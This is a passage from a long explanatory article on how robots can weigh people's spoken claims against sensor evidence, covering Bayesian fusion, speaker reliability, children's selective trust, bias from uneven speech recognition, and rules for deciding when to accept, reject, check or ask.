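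The ratio of 73 depends heavily on the assumption that false claims are spread evenly across all the labels. Mistakes tend to follow habit, so someone who has forgotten where they put the cup will probably name its usual place. If half of a speaker's false claims were "cupboard", the ratio would fall to 19 and the robot's final probability should be 16% instead of 42%. Wakayama and Ahmed note that a more realistic model of false claims could replace the even spread, but they don't test one in the Mars search.

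### A simulated search on Mars

Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method, which they call probabilistic semantic data association, on a simulated rover that had 250 time steps to find four rocks in a 50-metre square. The rocks were one large and one rounded specimen each of calcite and pyroxene, and the rover's detector covered only nine square metres in front of it. A simulated astronaut watched through the rover's navigation camera and a drone, and had an 80% chance of commenting at every eighth step. The astronaut's reported sightings were false 10% of the time when they came from the rover's camera and 20% of the time when they came from the drone's. The astronaut also left out size and shape, so "some good calcite" could mean either of two rocks. θ therefore has a separate value for each rock, as well as 0 for a false claim.

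| How the rover used the claims | Runs that found all four rocks, out of 20 | Average number of rocks found |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them (detector alone) | 0 | 2.4 |
| Trusted every claim | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gave them fixed weights | 14 | 3.4 |
| Winner takes all | 5 | 2.15 |
| Full method | 19 | 3.95 |

The rover found fewer rocks when it trusted every claim than when it ignored the astronaut. A false sighting moved probability away from the rock's true location, and later readings didn't correct this. With the full method, the rover could recover. In one run, the astronaut wrongly reported calcite just ahead, and the rover gave the report a 47% chance of being false. The rover checked, found nothing, shifted its belief back to the original area and found the rock there.

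The winner-takes-all method computes the same weights but keeps only the most probable explanation. If the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the rover acts as though the explanation weighted 0.5 were certain. Successful runs with this method averaged 113 metres, compared with 143 for the full method, but only five runs succeeded.

A simple rule could probably achieve more than the 14 successes with fixed weights. The tested version divided the weight equally among the rocks still missing. With four missing, each rock's estimate moved a quarter of the way towards the claim. With one missing, it moved the whole way, which left no allowance for a false report, and the rover often got stuck. A rule that always kept at least 10% of the weight on the previous estimate might have done better.

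The simulated astronaut was also never wrong when reporting that something was absent, so the experiment did not test how well the method handles false reports of this kind. A false claim that "the path is clear" could be the most dangerous thing a person tells a robot.

In a real deployment the robot wouldn't know the true rate of false claims, so Wakayama and Ahmed ran further sets of 20 searches in which the rover assumed the wrong one. Success rates were low when it assumed too few false claims. They were higher when it assumed the right number or too many, except when half of the claims were false, where even a rover that knew this often ran out of time. The formula may explain why. For a claim with a fit of 0.01, a robot that assumes a rate of 0.01 keeps 11% of its old belief, while one that assumes 0.3 keeps 84%. The first robot therefore has little of its old belief to return to if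 the claim is false. Assuming the higher rate loses some time when the claim is true, which matters little in a search for rocks but might matter more when someone shouts a warning.

### How much "near the table" narrows things down

All of this requires p(D | x), the probability that a person would use certain words if the object were at x. Two numbers are enough for "the stove is off", but for "near the table" the robot needs a number for every point in the room. *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) uses an older approach for a robot chasing a moving target indoors. The approach gives each phrase a score that varies with position, then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

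Sitdhipol and colleagues instead trained a network to read the probabilities off a map image. It learned first from artificial examples with clear-cut labels, then from ones with deliberately uncertain labels, and last from the yes-or-no answers of their 56 participants. They tested it on maps it hadn't seen, where a lower score meant it gave people's actual answers a higher probability. The network scored 0.384, rules written by experts 0.387 and random guessing 1.015. A score of 0.384 corresponds to giving the actual answer a probability of about 68%. On average the network only matched the rules, but it made fewer very bad predictions. For small buildings with notched outlines, for example, people ignored the notches when judging "near", and so did the network, while the rules followed every corner.

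They then ran 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag, in which a person typed what they saw through security cameras. The robot needed 1,054 steps on average when it used both the person's messages and its own camera, 2,021 with its camera alone and 1,804 with the messages alone. The interface showed the person the bag's true position whenever it came into a security camera's view. The experiment therefore shows the value of vague but well-informed messages, and the model has no equivalent of θ for poorly informed ones.

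A robot can also take a vague phrase too precisely. *Language as a Sensor* (Naveen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers the sentence "I left my backpack on the table" in a building with two tables. In its method, a language model lists the tables the speaker might mean and weights them, and a trained network then spreads probability over the likely spots on each one. The paper compares this method with several ways of getting the position and its uncertainty from general-purpose models, and finds these alternatives badly overconfident. On one set of scenes, the squared errors of one alternative were 24 times as large as its stated uncertainty implied, and on another set they were 57 times as large.

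Overconfidence did the most harm once the robot combined the descriptions with what its camera saw. In 44 simulated runs where the camera saw the object at some point, the robot assigned the correct location an average probability of 22.3% with the trained network and 13.0% with the best general-purpose model. The robot ended up assigning almost no probability to that location in 4.5% of runs with the trained network, compared with 39% to 52% with the general-purpose models.

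Naveen and colleagues conclude that a robot with one of the overconfident models would have been better off ignoring language. Their results support this only on a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily. With the camera alone, the robot ended up assigning almost no probability to the right spot in 79.5% of the same runs. In ten further runs where the object never came into view, using the camera alone did worst even on the logarithmic score. Using language with an overconfident model seems to have helped the robot more often than it hurt, though the errors were enormous when it did hurt.

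### When the robot is confident and wrong

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood of the new evidence, so a probability close to zero is hard to raise again. *LEGS-POMDP* (2026), a system that searches for objects using speech, gestures and a camera, guards against this by giving every object a minimum likelihood, even if it doesn't match the description. The f/H in Wakayama and Ahmed's formula also stops any single claim from reducing a location's probability to zero.

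Both safeguards protect the robot from a false claim, but not from its own false belief. In one of Wakayama and Ahmed's illustrations, the rover treated a correct report of calcite "near ahead" as less credible than a false report of calcite to its right, because its belief already favoured the right. When they rearranged the rocks so that the rover's starting belief gave the true locations low probability, the full method's successes dropped from 19 to 14 out of 20. They had also moved the rocks closer together, which makes mix-ups more likely, so the wrong starting belief may not explain the whole drop.

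Suppose the robot is nearly certain that the cup is in the dishwasher and gives the cupboard a probability of only 0.1%. The cup is actually in the cupboard, and someone says so. With the same speaker and vocabulary as before, the robot should raise the cupboard's probability to only 7%, which leaves a 93% chance that the claim is false. If a second person independently says the same thing, the probability rises to 84%. The robot can therefore correct its mistake, provided the claims are independent and nothing lowers the cupboard's probability between them.

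The robot may not recover from a wrong belief if it also lowers its trust in the speaker. Suppose it starts with a record of ten claims, one of them false, and counts each new claim as a fraction of a false claim, equal to the probability it assigns to the claim being false. Suppose also that a faulty camera keeps restoring its wrong belief. After five true corrections, the speaker's assumed false-claim rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.39, and the next correction has a likelihood ratio of about 14 instead of 73. This is a gradual version of the one-sided log in Elga's argument. Wakayama and Ahmed avoid this problem by keeping the false-claim rate fixed. A robot that learns a person's reliability as it goes, as in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (2023), should count a claim as false only after a check that doesn't depend on the disputed belief.

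Another remedy is to let the robot discount its own belief as well. Statisticians have studied this problem for measurements on a continuous scale. Suppose the robot believes the cup is at one end of a four-metre shelf and the person's description puts it at the other end, each with a standard deviation of half a metre. If both follow the usual bell curve, Bayes' rule gives an estimate in the middle of the shelf, where neither source puts the cup, with a smaller standard deviation than either source had. This happens because bell curves give large errors almost no probability. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, say that such priors may be called "dogmatic".

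When two sources disagree by enough and one has a heavier tail, meaning its probability curve falls away more slowly, Bayes' rule in effect discards that source. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review proofs of this and warn that they don't extend to models as complex as those in everyday use. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) extends them somewhat, and aims for priors that give nearly the same answer as ordinary ones when there is no conflict. The choice of tails therefore determines in advance whether the person's claim or the robot's sensor reading is overridden in a serious disagreement. In Wakayama and Ahmed's formula, only the claim can be overridden.

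The simplest way to do this for the cup is to reserve a small probability that the robot's belief about the cup is worthless. If the robot reserves 5% and spreads it evenly over the eight places, the cupboard's probability starts at 0.7% instead of 0.1%, and the first correction raises it to 35% instead of 7%. Naveen and colleagues suggest that a robot could also watch for persistent disagreement between speech and vision, and then reinterpret the sentence or ask the person about it.

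### Counting the same evidence twice

A person usually speaks once, while a camera may produce ten images a second. Suppose a person at the stove says it is off, and the robot multiplies the odds that it is on by 9.5 for every thermal image. Three images give a combined ratio of 857, and the probability of "off" falls from 67% after the first image to 2% after the third, in under half a second. But three images of the same plate from the same angle are nearly the same evidence, and a reflection in the first will be in the other two. Naveen and colleagues' system adds visual evidence at the camera's frame rate and counts each utterance once, on the assumption that all the observations are independent given the object's location. When speech and vision conflict, this could give the camera more weight merely because it supplies more observations.

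The person's claim can also repeat the robot's own evidence. In the interface that Wakayama and Ahmed propose, the astronaut sees the rover's camera view and a map of where it expects the rocks to be. Sitdhipol and colleagues' interface also showed the robot's current belief on the map. Both methods still treat what the person says as independent of the robot's evidence.

Suppose the robot's screen shows "stove on" and a person who has seen the screen says "the stove's on". With the earlier percentages, people say "on" 95% of the time when the stove is on and 2% of the time when it is off, a ratio of 47.5. Multiplying this by 9.5 for the reading gives a 99.8% probability that the stove is on. But if the person only read the screen, their claim adds nothing and the probability should stay at about 90%. If people repeat the screen half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, the ratio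 for "on" drops from 47.5 to 1.9.

A person who contradicts the screen isn't copying it, so in the same example a claim of "off" keeps its full ratio of 19.6. A robot that shows people its beliefs should therefore discount their agreement much more than their disagreement. A system that treats clashing claims as suspect does roughly the opposite.

The person and the robot may also make the same mistake without either copying the other. Suppose a cup's reflection in an oven door looks like a cup on the counter. When there is no cup on the counter, the camera wrongly reports one 10% of the time and a person does so 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong together 0.5% of the time. But if a misleading reflection is present 4% of the time and always fools both, they are wrong together about 4% of the time. If each independently reports a real cup 90% of the time,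 both reporting a cup is about 20 times as likely when there is one as when there isn't, but a robot that assumed independent errors would use a ratio of 162.

Ajgl and Straka (2024), in *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, call problems like the repeated display "common information" and problems like the shared reflection "common noise". The best remedy for common information is to keep track of it. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, do this for networks of sensors with an algorithm that records which estimates already share data. A robot could similarly log what was on its screen when the person spoke. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors exchange what is new in each measurement instead of their full conclusions. A robot following this advice would ask a person "What did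 you see?" instead of "Where do you think it is?"

Keeping track doesn't help with a reflection, because no log records it. The robot can treat the possibility of a reflection as another unknown and estimate it along with the cup, or it can look for a source with a different view. *Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks reports among robots by working out which of them had the object in view. If a robot should have seen the object and didn't, that counts against the report, but a robot facing the other way is ignored. A robot can often see where a person is, so it can check a person's claims in the same way. This check helps less when every witness stands in the same place, since all of them may see the same reflection.

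If the robot can't tell how far two sources overlap, it can use covariance intersection, a rule that remains safe whatever the overlap is. For two estimates with variances A and B, it sets the combined variance V by

1/V = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Treating them as independent would halve the variance to 0.5, which is unjustified if one is a copy of the other. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1. The equivalent for odds is to raise each likelihood ratio to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Two copies of the stove reading would then give 9.5 again, not 90.

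This rule gives independent evidence too little weight. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic because the method treats all the data as fully correlated. If three family members come in separately and report the same cup with equal reliability, a robot using this rule would be no surer after the third report than after the first. In the original stove conflict, equal powers would lower the probability of "off" from 67% to 59%. The rule also takes each source's ratio as given, so it can't correct a claim that the robot has overrated.

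A robot can check whether it is overcounting by comparing its actual errors with the errors it expected. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises engineers to monitor this continuously and to treat a lasting mismatch as a sign that they have missed a correlation, a timing error or a source of noise. For example, if a robot is 99% sure where things are but finds them there only 85% of the time, it has probably been counting some evidence twice.

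## How much weight a particular speaker deserves

Wakayama and Ahmed's formula needs the speaker's false-claim rate, which a robot in a real home would have to estimate. One rate per person isn't enough. A grandfather who has cooked on the same stove for thirty years can read its dial at a glance and has no reason to lie, but if he calls "it's off" from the garden, he may only be guessing.

Elizabeth Fricker divides trustworthiness into competence and sincerity. The grandfather's competence and sincerity are the same in both places, but his vantage point, meaning whether he was in a position to find out the fact in question, changes. All three depend on the subject. He may be competent about stoves but not about the thermostat, or he may lie about how many biscuits he has eaten but be truthful about everything else.

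Children as young as three take a speaker's vantage point into account. Robinson, Butterfill and Nurmsoo (2011), in *Gaining Knowledge via Other Minds*, describe earlier experiments in which an adult told children about a hidden toy. The children believed her about its colour only if she had looked at it, and about its softness only if she had felt it.

A speaker's vantage point can matter more than anything else about them. Suppose the grandfather is right 95% of the time when he is standing at the stove. When he is in the garden, there is a 50% chance that he checked the dial on his way out, in which case he is still right 95% of the time. Otherwise he guesses and is right half the time. His claims from the garden are then right 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 72.5% of the time. If he is equally reliable about "on" and "off", his likelihood ratio equals the odds that he is right, so it falls from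 19 at the stove to about 2.6 in the garden.

### Keeping a record

A robot can estimate how often a speaker is right from claims it has already checked. A standard tool for this is the Beta distribution, a probability curve over the possible values of an unknown rate p. Its height at p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

and its mean is a / (a + b). Here a is the number of right claims and b the number of wrong ones, so the robot updates its estimate by adding one to the appropriate count.

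Suppose a speaker starts with counts of 8 right and 2 wrong, for a mean of 0.80. If one of her next four claims is right and three are wrong, the counts become 9 and 5, and the mean falls to 9/14, or about 0.64. On a yes-or-no question, her likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.8, so her word now changes the robot's belief only slightly. If she had started with 80 right and 20 wrong, the same four claims would have lowered the mean only to 0.78.

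A long record makes the estimate stable, which is a drawback if the speaker changes. In a paper on how children decide whom to trust, Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that a person's reliability is likely to fluctuate, so assessments of it need continual updating. A robot can do this by shrinking the old counts before adding new ones. If it halved the 8 and 2 first, the four new claims would bring the mean to 5/9, or 0.56.

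The counts also don't show why a claim was wrong. Suppose the speaker made the first ten claims and the one new correct claim beside the stove, but shouted the three new wrong ones from upstairs. Her record at the stove is then 9 right and 2 wrong, a mean of 0.82, and the errors from upstairs are no reason to trust her less when she is standing there.

Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009), in *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, tested whether children excuse a speaker's past mistakes if the speaker was poorly informed. A puppet made three mistakes about a toy hidden in a tunnel. For some of the 67 children, the puppet had an excuse, such as having felt but not seen a toy that could only be identified by its colour. For the rest, it had examined the toy properly. The puppet then examined two more toys properly and contradicted the child's guess each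 time. Of the children who had seen excusable mistakes, 71% believed the puppet both times, compared with 34% of the others.

The same researchers had found the opposite a year earlier. Children did not excuse a speaker who had misnamed objects while blindfolded, even though they understood why she had been wrong. One explanation they consider is that children are stricter about words, which they will use again, than about a single hidden toy. A robot can make this allowance every time if it stores the speaker's location with each claim.

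### When the sensor decides who was right

All this assumes that the robot can tell which claims were right. If it checks them against its own sensors and a sensor is faulty, it will learn to distrust truthful people.

Suppose a person is right about the stove 95% of the time and the robot's thermal camera is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

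0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77

A robot that checks the person's claims against the camera will therefore estimate that 23% of them are false, when only 5% are. A longer record only makes it more confident in the wrong number. The person and the camera would also agree 77% of the time if the person were right 80% of the time and the camera 95%, so the agreement rate can't show which is less reliable. Critics of reductionism describe a larger version of this circularity, in which Alice's reliability is checked against Bill's word and Bill's against Alice's.

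One solution is to score a claim only after an independent check. For example, if a speaker says there is a cup in the cupboard, the robot can check by closing its gripper on it. A contact probe can show whether a plate is hot, though not always whether the burner is on. But the robot never gets to check most claims this way, and the ones it does check may not be representative.

To estimate how often a person is right, a robot needs to check both claims that conflict with its camera and a random sample of those that don't, then weight the two groups by how common they are. With the figures above, the person and the camera disagree 23% of the time, and the person is right in 83% of those disagreements. A robot that checked only the disagreements would therefore estimate 83% for someone who is right 95% of the time, even if every check were perfect.

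The other solution is to add a third source, which lets the robot estimate the reliability of the person and the sensor together. Suppose the kitchen has a power meter on the stove's circuit that is right 90% of the time, because an electric plate that is on can go a while without drawing current. The robot doesn't know any of the three accuracies, but it can count how often each pair of sources agrees.

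| Pair | Agreement | Twice the agreement, minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person and camera | 77% | 0.54 |
| Person and meter | 86% | 0.72 |
| Camera and meter | 74% | 0.48 |

Converting accuracy in the same way gives a score of 0 to a source that guesses and 1 to a perfect source. When errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each number in the last column is the product of the two sources' scores. The person's score is therefore √(0.54 × 0.72 / 0.48) = 0.9, or 95% accuracy. The same calculation gives 80% for the camera, so the robot has identified the camera as the faulty sensor without learning for certain whether the stove was on.

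The method assumes that all three sources do better than guessing, and it fails if two of them share their errors. If the person reads the meter's display before speaking, the person and the meter will agree too often and the camera will look worse than it is. Wakayama and Ahmed describe similar earlier work that estimates both what happened and each person's rates of false alarms and missed detections. That work covers events that either happen or don't, not claims that might refer to any of several objects.

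### Whom children trust

Psychologists have tested how children learn whom to believe while they are still learning what is true. In the usual experiment, a child watches two people name familiar objects. One calls a ball a "ball" and the other calls it a "shoe". The two then give different names, "mido" and "loma", to an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called.

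In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three experiments of this type with 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the previously accurate speaker and accepted that speaker's words, but 3-year-olds showed no such preference. Both ages trusted a speaker who seemed to know the answer over one who admitted ignorance. *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) reports later research in which 3-year-olds could also keep track of accuracy if the speakers stayed in the same places, the experimenter repeated what they said, and there was one more round of naming.

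A speaker's confidence counts for less once the listener knows how accurate the speaker has been. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers who knew only how confident two speakers seemed took the confident one's answer 59% of the time. When they had first heard the confident speaker make mistakes about familiar animals, this fell to about 40%.

Many three-year-olds keep trusting a person who repeatedly misleads them, even about something they could work out for themselves. The Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told* describes a game designed by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, in which an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups and told the child it was under the other. After eight rounds, nine of the 16 children had never found the sticker. Other children saw the adult silently put an arrow on the wrong cup,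 and they soon learned to ignore the arrow. *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* reports a second study, in which children were more likely to be fooled by a speaker they could see than by one they could only hear.

The arrow and the spoken claim had the same record, so something about speech itself kept the children's trust high. A designer could give a robot the same fault by setting its trust in speech high and never updating it. Age makes a difference, though. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most 3-year-olds went by what the adult said, while 4- and 5-year-olds went by what they had seen.

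Some of this deference may be politeness. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim and found it false, yet 43% still endorsed it with one type of experimenter and 29% with another. Children's words and actions may therefore be a poor guide to their beliefs, and designers could likewise misjudge what a robot believes from a log of its actions.

*Children’s Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations* (Bridgers, Buchsbaum and colleagues, 2015) reports the experiment closest to the robot's problem. An adult told 4- and 5-year-olds that one of two blocks was better at making a machine light up and play music. She said either that she had played with the blocks a lot or that she was only guessing. The children then saw the block she had recommended work on two tries out of six and the other block on two out of three. Of 19 children, 10 still chose her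 block as the better one when she had claimed to know, but only 2 of 19 did when she had said she was guessing.

When the adult came back and confidently recommended one of two new blocks, about half the children in each group followed her advice. All 16 children in a comparison group, who had not seen her contradicted, followed similar advice. So the children combined her word with the machine's behaviour, then used the result to revise their trust in her. In a second experiment, the block she recommended never worked and the other always did. All 32 children went by what they saw, but they trusted her next recommendation no less than the children in the first experiment had.

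Bridgers and colleagues suggest that some children may have blamed the conflict on a flat battery or bad wiring. Those children would have been nearly right, because an experimenter was controlling the machine with a hidden switch. The others trusted a person less because of a rigged machine. A robot would make the same mistake if it lowered a speaker's reliability score for disagreeing with a faulty camera.

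### Robots built on these experiments

Patacchiola and Cangelosi turned this kind of selective trust into a small probability model in 2016, with separate variables for what the informant believes and says and what the robot believes and does. In *Would a robot trust you?* (2019), Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues put the model into Pepper, a humanoid robot, and gave it a test that other researchers had designed for children. In the original test, 90 children watched an adult either help or trick someone who was looking for a sticker in one of two boxes. The same adult then advised the child, and only the 5-year-olds treated helpers and trickers differently.

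The robot Pepper played six rounds with each person. In each round, the person put a sticker in one of two marked places and told Pepper where to look. Pepper looked there, recorded whether its camera found the sticker, and used these records to build a model of that person. Afterwards it favoured the place a helper named by 0.65 to 0.35, and favoured the opposite place by the same margin when a tricker gave the advice. A second version, meant to resemble younger children, recorded each trick as an honest belief and kept being deceived.

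Pepper could use the trickers' claims well because they were always wrong. When a question has two possible answers, someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right, while someone who is right half the time is no help. Few people in a home will be as consistent as the trickers.

The test also varied only honesty, one of the three things that make a speaker reliable. Every informant had placed the sticker personally, so they all had perfect competence and a perfect vantage point. Vinanzi and colleagues say the model can tell a trick from an honest mistake, but every false claim in the experiment was a lie.

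Pepper's scoring is also circular, because it used its own camera to judge who had told the truth. If glare had hidden any sticker in the left-hand place, Pepper would have recorded three of a helper's six truthful suggestions as tricks. Searching the other place too would have exposed the fault, because the sticker had to be in one of them.

When the robot Pepper meets a stranger, it builds a model from its memories of other people. It draws five past episodes, adds a copy of each with the two places swapped, and learns from all ten. Surprising episodes, such as a trick by someone who usually helps, can count up to three times, and older ones count for less. In simulations, a robot that had known eight people, most of whom tricked it, tended to distrust the next person it met, while one that had known mostly helpers tended to trust them. Lange, Kirtay and Hafner (2023), in *From Human to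 Robot Interactions*, knew of no study of how people judge a robot with this kind of trust model.

### Speakers the robot may underrate

A robot with that history gives a stranger's claims less weight because of what eight other people did. A more serious version of this is what Miranda Fricker (a different philosopher from Elizabeth Fricker) calls testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to her 2007 book when it describes this form of epistemic injustice. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe a truthful Black defendant.

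On her account, an innocent misjudgement is not testimonial injustice, because prejudice involves resisting evidence. A robot with a miscalibrated record might therefore be innocent in her sense. That would hardly help the person it ignores, and its designers would not have the same excuse once they knew about the problem.

Uneven speech recognition could easily lead a robot to give some speakers' claims the wrong weight. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large American companies and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably out of date, but *Talking to Robots* shows that recognition was still uneven in 2025.

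Suppose two residents are each right about the stove 95% of the time. The speech recogniser garbles 2% of one resident's claims and 12% of the other's, and the robot scores every garbled claim as wrong. Their recorded accuracy will approach 93% and 84%, which gives likelihood ratios of about 13 and 5. The second resident's word then counts for less than half as much, even when the robot has heard it perfectly. The robot can avoid this by tracking the recogniser's error rate for each speaker separately from the speaker's own error rate, and by scoring a claim only when the transcript is known to be right.

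Dementia is harder because the speaker's competence really has changed, though seldom equally for every subject. Someone who can't remember whether they had lunch may still be right about being cold, what they like to eat and the cup in front of them. They may also be clearer in the morning than in the evening. If the robot kept a single reliability score for them, their mistakes about lunch would lower its trust in everything else they say. The most worrying case is probably "someone took my purse". False accusations of theft are a familiar symptom of dementia, but people with dementia also get robbed, and a robot that has learned to discount what they say would make a real theft easier to get away with.

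The argument for letting the robot use what it knows about groups is that a new speaker has no record, so the starting counts have to come from other people. If the robot starts everybody at one right and one wrong, it ignores the fact that adults are usually right about objects in front of them, and it gives a toddler's word on the stove the same weight as an electrician's. On average, accurate group information will improve its first judgements. Children use such information and then let the speaker's record correct it. Corriveau and colleagues (2012) cite an experiment in which 3- and 4-year-olds trusted an adult over another child until the adult, but not the child, turned out to be inaccurate.

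One argument against starting from a group's figures is that correcting them for an individual can take a long time. Suppose the robot starts members of one group at 8 right and 2 wrong and members of another at 6 and 4. One person from each group then makes ten claims, all correct. Their means are now 0.90 and 0.80, and their likelihood ratios 9 and 4, so the second person has less than half the influence of the first despite an identical record. The correction may never come if the robot rarely acts on the second person's claims and so rarely finds out that they were right. The group's figures may also be wrong from the start if they come from the same recogniser or the same faulty camera.

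The size of the starting counts makes a large difference. If they added up to one claim instead of ten, the two means after ten correct claims would be 0.98 and 0.96. The kind of group also matters. An electrician's training helps them judge whether a circuit is live, and a resident is more likely than a visitor to know which jar holds the sugar. An accent has no bearing on either kind of knowledge. If it predicts errors in the robot's log, the most likely cause is the microphone or the speech recogniser, and the robot should correct for those instead of trusting the speaker less.

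## When to accept, reject, check or ask

A robot that gives "the stove is off" a probability of 67% can act as if the claim were true, act as if it were false, check the dial, or ask the person about it. The choice depends on the probability, the harm each mistake would do, and how much effort it would take to find out more.

In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for this choice called GAVA. It calculates each response's expected loss by multiplying the severity of each bad outcome by its probability, then picks the response with the smallest expected loss.

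### Four expected losses

Let π be the probability that the claim is true, given the robot's evidence and what it knows about the speaker. Accepting the claim is a mistake only if it is false, and rejecting it is a mistake only if it is true:

loss from accepting = (1 − π) × cost of false acceptance

loss from rejecting = π × cost of false rejection

If the robot could only accept or reject a claim, it should accept the claim when π, the probability that it is true, is above a threshold. That threshold is the loss from false acceptance divided by the sum of the losses from false acceptance and false rejection. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the loss from false acceptance is ten times as large, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

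Asking the speaker takes up their time, and the reply may not help. Let γ be the probability that the reply settles the question and η the probability that such a reply is correct. Then

loss from asking = cost of asking + (1 − γ) × F + γ(1 − η) × M

Here F is the smaller of the first two losses, because a robot that gets no useful reply must still accept or reject the claim. M is the average loss from believing a wrong reply, which is π times the loss from a false rejection plus (1 − π) times the loss from a false acceptance.

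Looking has a cost too, and a probability ρ of settling the question. If it fails, the robot is left with the best of the other three responses, whose loss is r:

loss from looking = cost of looking + (1 − ρ) × r

The value of information is how much the robot expects looking to reduce its loss, which is r minus the loss from looking. GAVA looks whenever this value is positive. If a look always settles the question, the robot should look whenever the loss from the look itself is less than r.

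The table applies the rule to three cases, on the assumption that both looks and replies are perfectly reliable.

| Case | Accept | Reject | Ask | Look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saltshaker, 50% likely to be where the person says | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.10** |
| "The stove is off", 95% likely, family staying in | **0.30** | 5.70 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| "The stove is off", 95% likely, family leaving for the weekend | 3.00 | 5.70 | 1.75 | **1.00** |

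In Cheng and colleagues' saltshaker example, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and a simulated person claims that the saltshaker is at cabinet 2. The agent has no evidence either way and each mistake carries a penalty of 1, so looking is penalized 0.15 less than asking. The agent goes to the cabinet and finds it closed, so it still can't tell whether the claim is true. It then opens the door and finds a glass bottle and a plate but no saltshaker, so it rejects the claim.

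The stove cases use the penalties from the paper's later experiments, which are 6 for either mistake, 1.75 for a question and 1 for an action. If the family is staying in, somebody would soon notice a burner that was on, and the robot should take the person's word at an expected loss of 0.30. If everyone is about to leave for the weekend, the penalty for wrongly accepting the claim might be 60. The expected loss from accepting then rises to 3, so the robot should look. The person is just as reliable as before, and explaining this might help the robot cause less offence when it goes to check.

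If wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one are each six times as bad as having to look, the robot should accept claims that are more than 83% likely to be true, reject those below 17%, and look in between. The claim about the stove is 67% likely to be true, so the robot should look even when the family is at home. If wrongly accepting a claim is 60 times as bad as having to look, the robot should accept without looking only above 98%.

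### Paired claims in a simulated household

Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator in which an agent issues commands such as "go to cabinet 2" and reads a description of what it finds. For each of 162 checkpoints, all at the start of a task before the agent had moved, they wrote a true claim about where an object was and a false one that named another reachable place. Each claim had a neutral, a doubtful and an authoritative wording, for a total of 972. The agent received every claim already interpreted, so the wordings tested the software, not whether a confident speaker is more persuasive.

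The decision rule received the task, the text so far, the legal commands and the claim. The true locations were in a separate file, and a separate process answered any questions. The researchers also made the pairing symmetrical, so if a true claim about cabinet 2 had a false partner about shelf 1, a true claim about shelf 1 would have had a false partner about cabinet 2. Simple attempts to guess the true claim from the pairing alone scored about 50%.

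Always accepting claims and always rejecting them were each right 50% of the time, and accepting any claim that named a reachable place did no better. GAVA and a rule that always looked were right every time. These results are unsurprising, because half the claims were false by design and the simulator lists everything in a cabinet once it is open. Removing parts of the method was more informative. A version that drew no conclusion from an object's absence accepted true claims once it had looked, but never rejected a false one. A version that couldn't open containers settled only 86% of claims in one set of tasks and 77% in the other.

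The researchers then had the agent carry out the tasks and added up the costs. When the simulated speaker always answered correctly, GAVA cost slightly less than always looking, because asking a question sometimes cost less than walking to a cabinet and opening it. But GAVA did no better than a simple rule that looked whenever looking was likely to cost less than asking. With a 50% claim and perfect answers, the source of information that costs less is always the right one, so the rest of the formula makes no difference.

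GAVA did better once it had a prior for where objects usually are. Cheng and colleagues counted object locations in the simulator's training games and added one to each count. If an object had been in the claimed place seven times and never in the alternative, the claim would start with a probability of 8/9, and the agent would accept it at an expected loss of 0.67. With three sightings, the probability would start at 4/5, and the agent would look. This prior favoured the true claim in 71 of 85 pairs. It lowered the average total penalty for actions, questions and mistakes by 0.42 per run, and GAVA made 4 errors in 340 runs.

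The researchers then fixed the method and repeated the test on the other 77 checkpoints. The reduction in loss was 0.52, and GAVA made 4 errors in 308 runs, compared with 32 for a rule with the same prior that could only accept or reject. The comparison with a well-calibrated version that could ask but not look was inconclusive. That version had the same prior and accurate information about how reliable the speaker's replies were. GAVA's average loss was 0.21 lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 lower to 0.22 higher, and the two tied at 63 of the 77 checkpoints. So the study doesn't establish that being able to look helps a robot that already asks when it should.

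Always accepting scored 50%, but it would probably do much better with real people, who are probably right about their own cupboards much more than half the time. If they were right 95% of the time, always accepting would be too, without any looking or asking. The mistakes were also mild, because an agent that believed a false claim only went to the wrong place first, and every method still completed every task. The researchers chose the penalty of 6 themselves and did not base it on measured harm.

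### When looks and answers can be wrong

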